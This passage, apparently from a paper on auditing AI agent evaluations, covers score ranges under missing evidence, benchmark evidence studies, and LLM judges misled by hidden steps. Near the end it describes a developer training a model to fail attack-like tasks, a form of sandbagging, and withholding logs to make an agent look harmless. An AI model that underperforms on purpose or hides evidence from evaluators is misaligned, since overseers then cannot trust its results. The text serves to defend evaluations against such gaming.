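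Some failures that a developer causes deliberately will still look like ordinary outages. The simplest response is to score an unverified run like a missing one, against the developer's interest, so that the developer gains nothing by causing a failure. This also penalizes honest developers for real outages, so the rules should allow a fixed number of repeat attempts under new run numbers.

### Scores with missing evidence

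Suppose a capability test has 100 registered tasks. The evidence confirms 62 passes and 29 failures, and the auditor can't verify the other 9 runs. If all nine failed, the score is 62%, and if all nine passed, it is 71%. The developer should report 62 to 71%. With n₊ verified passes and n_? unverified runs out of N, the range is

[n₊/N, (n₊ + n_?)/N].

The range doesn't depend on why the evidence is missing, so it holds even if the developer chose which records to withhold. Dropping the nine runs would give 62 out of 91, or 68%, which a developer could raise by hiding more failures.

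On a danger test, the regulator should look at the upper end of the range of possible success rates. If 3 of 100 runs are verified successful attacks and 9 are unverified, the agent succeeded in 3% to 12% of runs. If the limit is 5%, the developer hasn't shown that the agent is below it.

These ranges don't account for sampling error, and another 100 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. Adding the usual 95% margins of error at both ends widens the first range to roughly 52 to 80%.

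*Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* (Gao and Zhou, 2026) applied such ranges to five existing benchmarks. Gao and Zhou wrote a checklist for each task, based on the benchmark's own definition of success, and compared it with the files saved from each run. The files could support the claimed result, contradict it, or leave it unknown. Gao and Zhou didn't change the agents, tasks or original scoring programs.

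| Benchmark | Reported score | Range supported by evidence | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% |
| tau3-retail | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% | 16.7% |
| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |

The AndroidWorld range is wide because many records don't include the phone's final state. For tau3-retail, AgentDojo and MiniWoB, the reported score is above the range because the saved files contradicted some passes. The tau3-retail scorer, for example, could accept a run in which a required action had failed. These problems can occur even when the developer is honest. AppWorld's result suggests that a benchmark can avoid them by saving the right evidence.

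*AgentEval* (Ruiqi Gao, 2026) describes a system that fixes each task's obligations before the run and saves the evidence needed to check them. Of 32 test runs, 30 finished, with 23 passes, 2 failures and 5 unknowns. The pass rate is therefore 76.7% if the unknowns all count as failures and 93.3% if they all count as passes. In the five unknown runs, the agent asked for clarification and got no trusted answer, so the correct result was undefined. Gao therefore warns against treating this range as a bound on the true success rate, which would require every run to have a definite outcome and every verified label to be correct.

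That range excludes the two interrupted runs, which Gao reports separately. That is fine for a research study. But if the developer might have caused the interruptions, those runs should count as unknown, and the range becomes 71.9 to 93.8%.

Scoring software must also distinguish missing evidence from evidence of failure. Gao copied the records of 192 retail runs, 187 of which had completed the required return, and removed essential fields from the copies. A simple checker marked all 192 copies as failures, while a more careful one marked them all as unknown. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the simple checker would let a developer make an agent look harmless by withholding its logs. When Gao hid the evidence for only 96 of the runs, the possible completion rate ranged from 47.9 to 97.9%, which includes the true rate of 97.4%. *EIO-Agents* (2026) likewise uses separate labels for invalid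 evidence, incomplete evidence and evaluator errors, and never counts an unknown result as a pass.

A file may be intact and still be the wrong one for the evaluation. Gao made 48 altered sets of evidence, some of which had the wrong random seed, task specification or registration. A checker that checked only file hashes accepted 36 of them, while one that also checked what each file belonged to rejected all 48.

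A developer that chooses what to save can influence the result without forging anything when language models act as judges. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, showed judges the same runs with some steps hidden behind a single summary action or a second agent. About 31% of the verdicts that had been correct became wrong or unusable. Restoring the hidden steps, including those removed by shortening the history, recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that removing screenshots changed 25 verdicts by two judges. Auditors who use such judges should therefore require detailed records and specify what those records must include before the test.

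### Genuine data and flawed tests

If the freight company publishes the wrong charge for one product, an attestation of that charge is still valid, because it establishes only where the charge came from. If the designer also copied the wrong charge into the answer key, an agent that repeats the mistake passes and one that corrects it fails. The designer can reduce this risk by checking important facts against an independent source when writing the key.

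Many tests are themselves flawed, and a commitment to a scoring rule preserves any mistake in it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten benchmarks and found that in seven, an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it. Seven had unreliable scoring, and all ten had shortcomings in their reports. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found eight valid solutions that the checkers of OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, had missed. A proof that the committed checker ran correctly would have confirmed those wrong verdicts.

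A developer can also get a low score on a danger test by giving the agent poor instructions, few tools or a small budget. Vaccaro notes that allowing more tokens, turns or tool calls can change an agent's strategy as well as its average performance. The developer could also train the model to fail on tasks that look like attacks, and a proof would correctly show that the committed model failed. The auditor should therefore choose the harness and budget, and try to get the model's best performance. Even then, a model might have a hidden ability that the auditor doesn't know how to bring out.

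A good result on one safety test also can't stand in for a result on another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared scores from several agent-safety benchmarks and found that they aren't interchangeable versions of a single ranking. A regulator who wants to know whether an agent can attack a power grid needs a test of that ability, even if the developer has proved its score on a different test.
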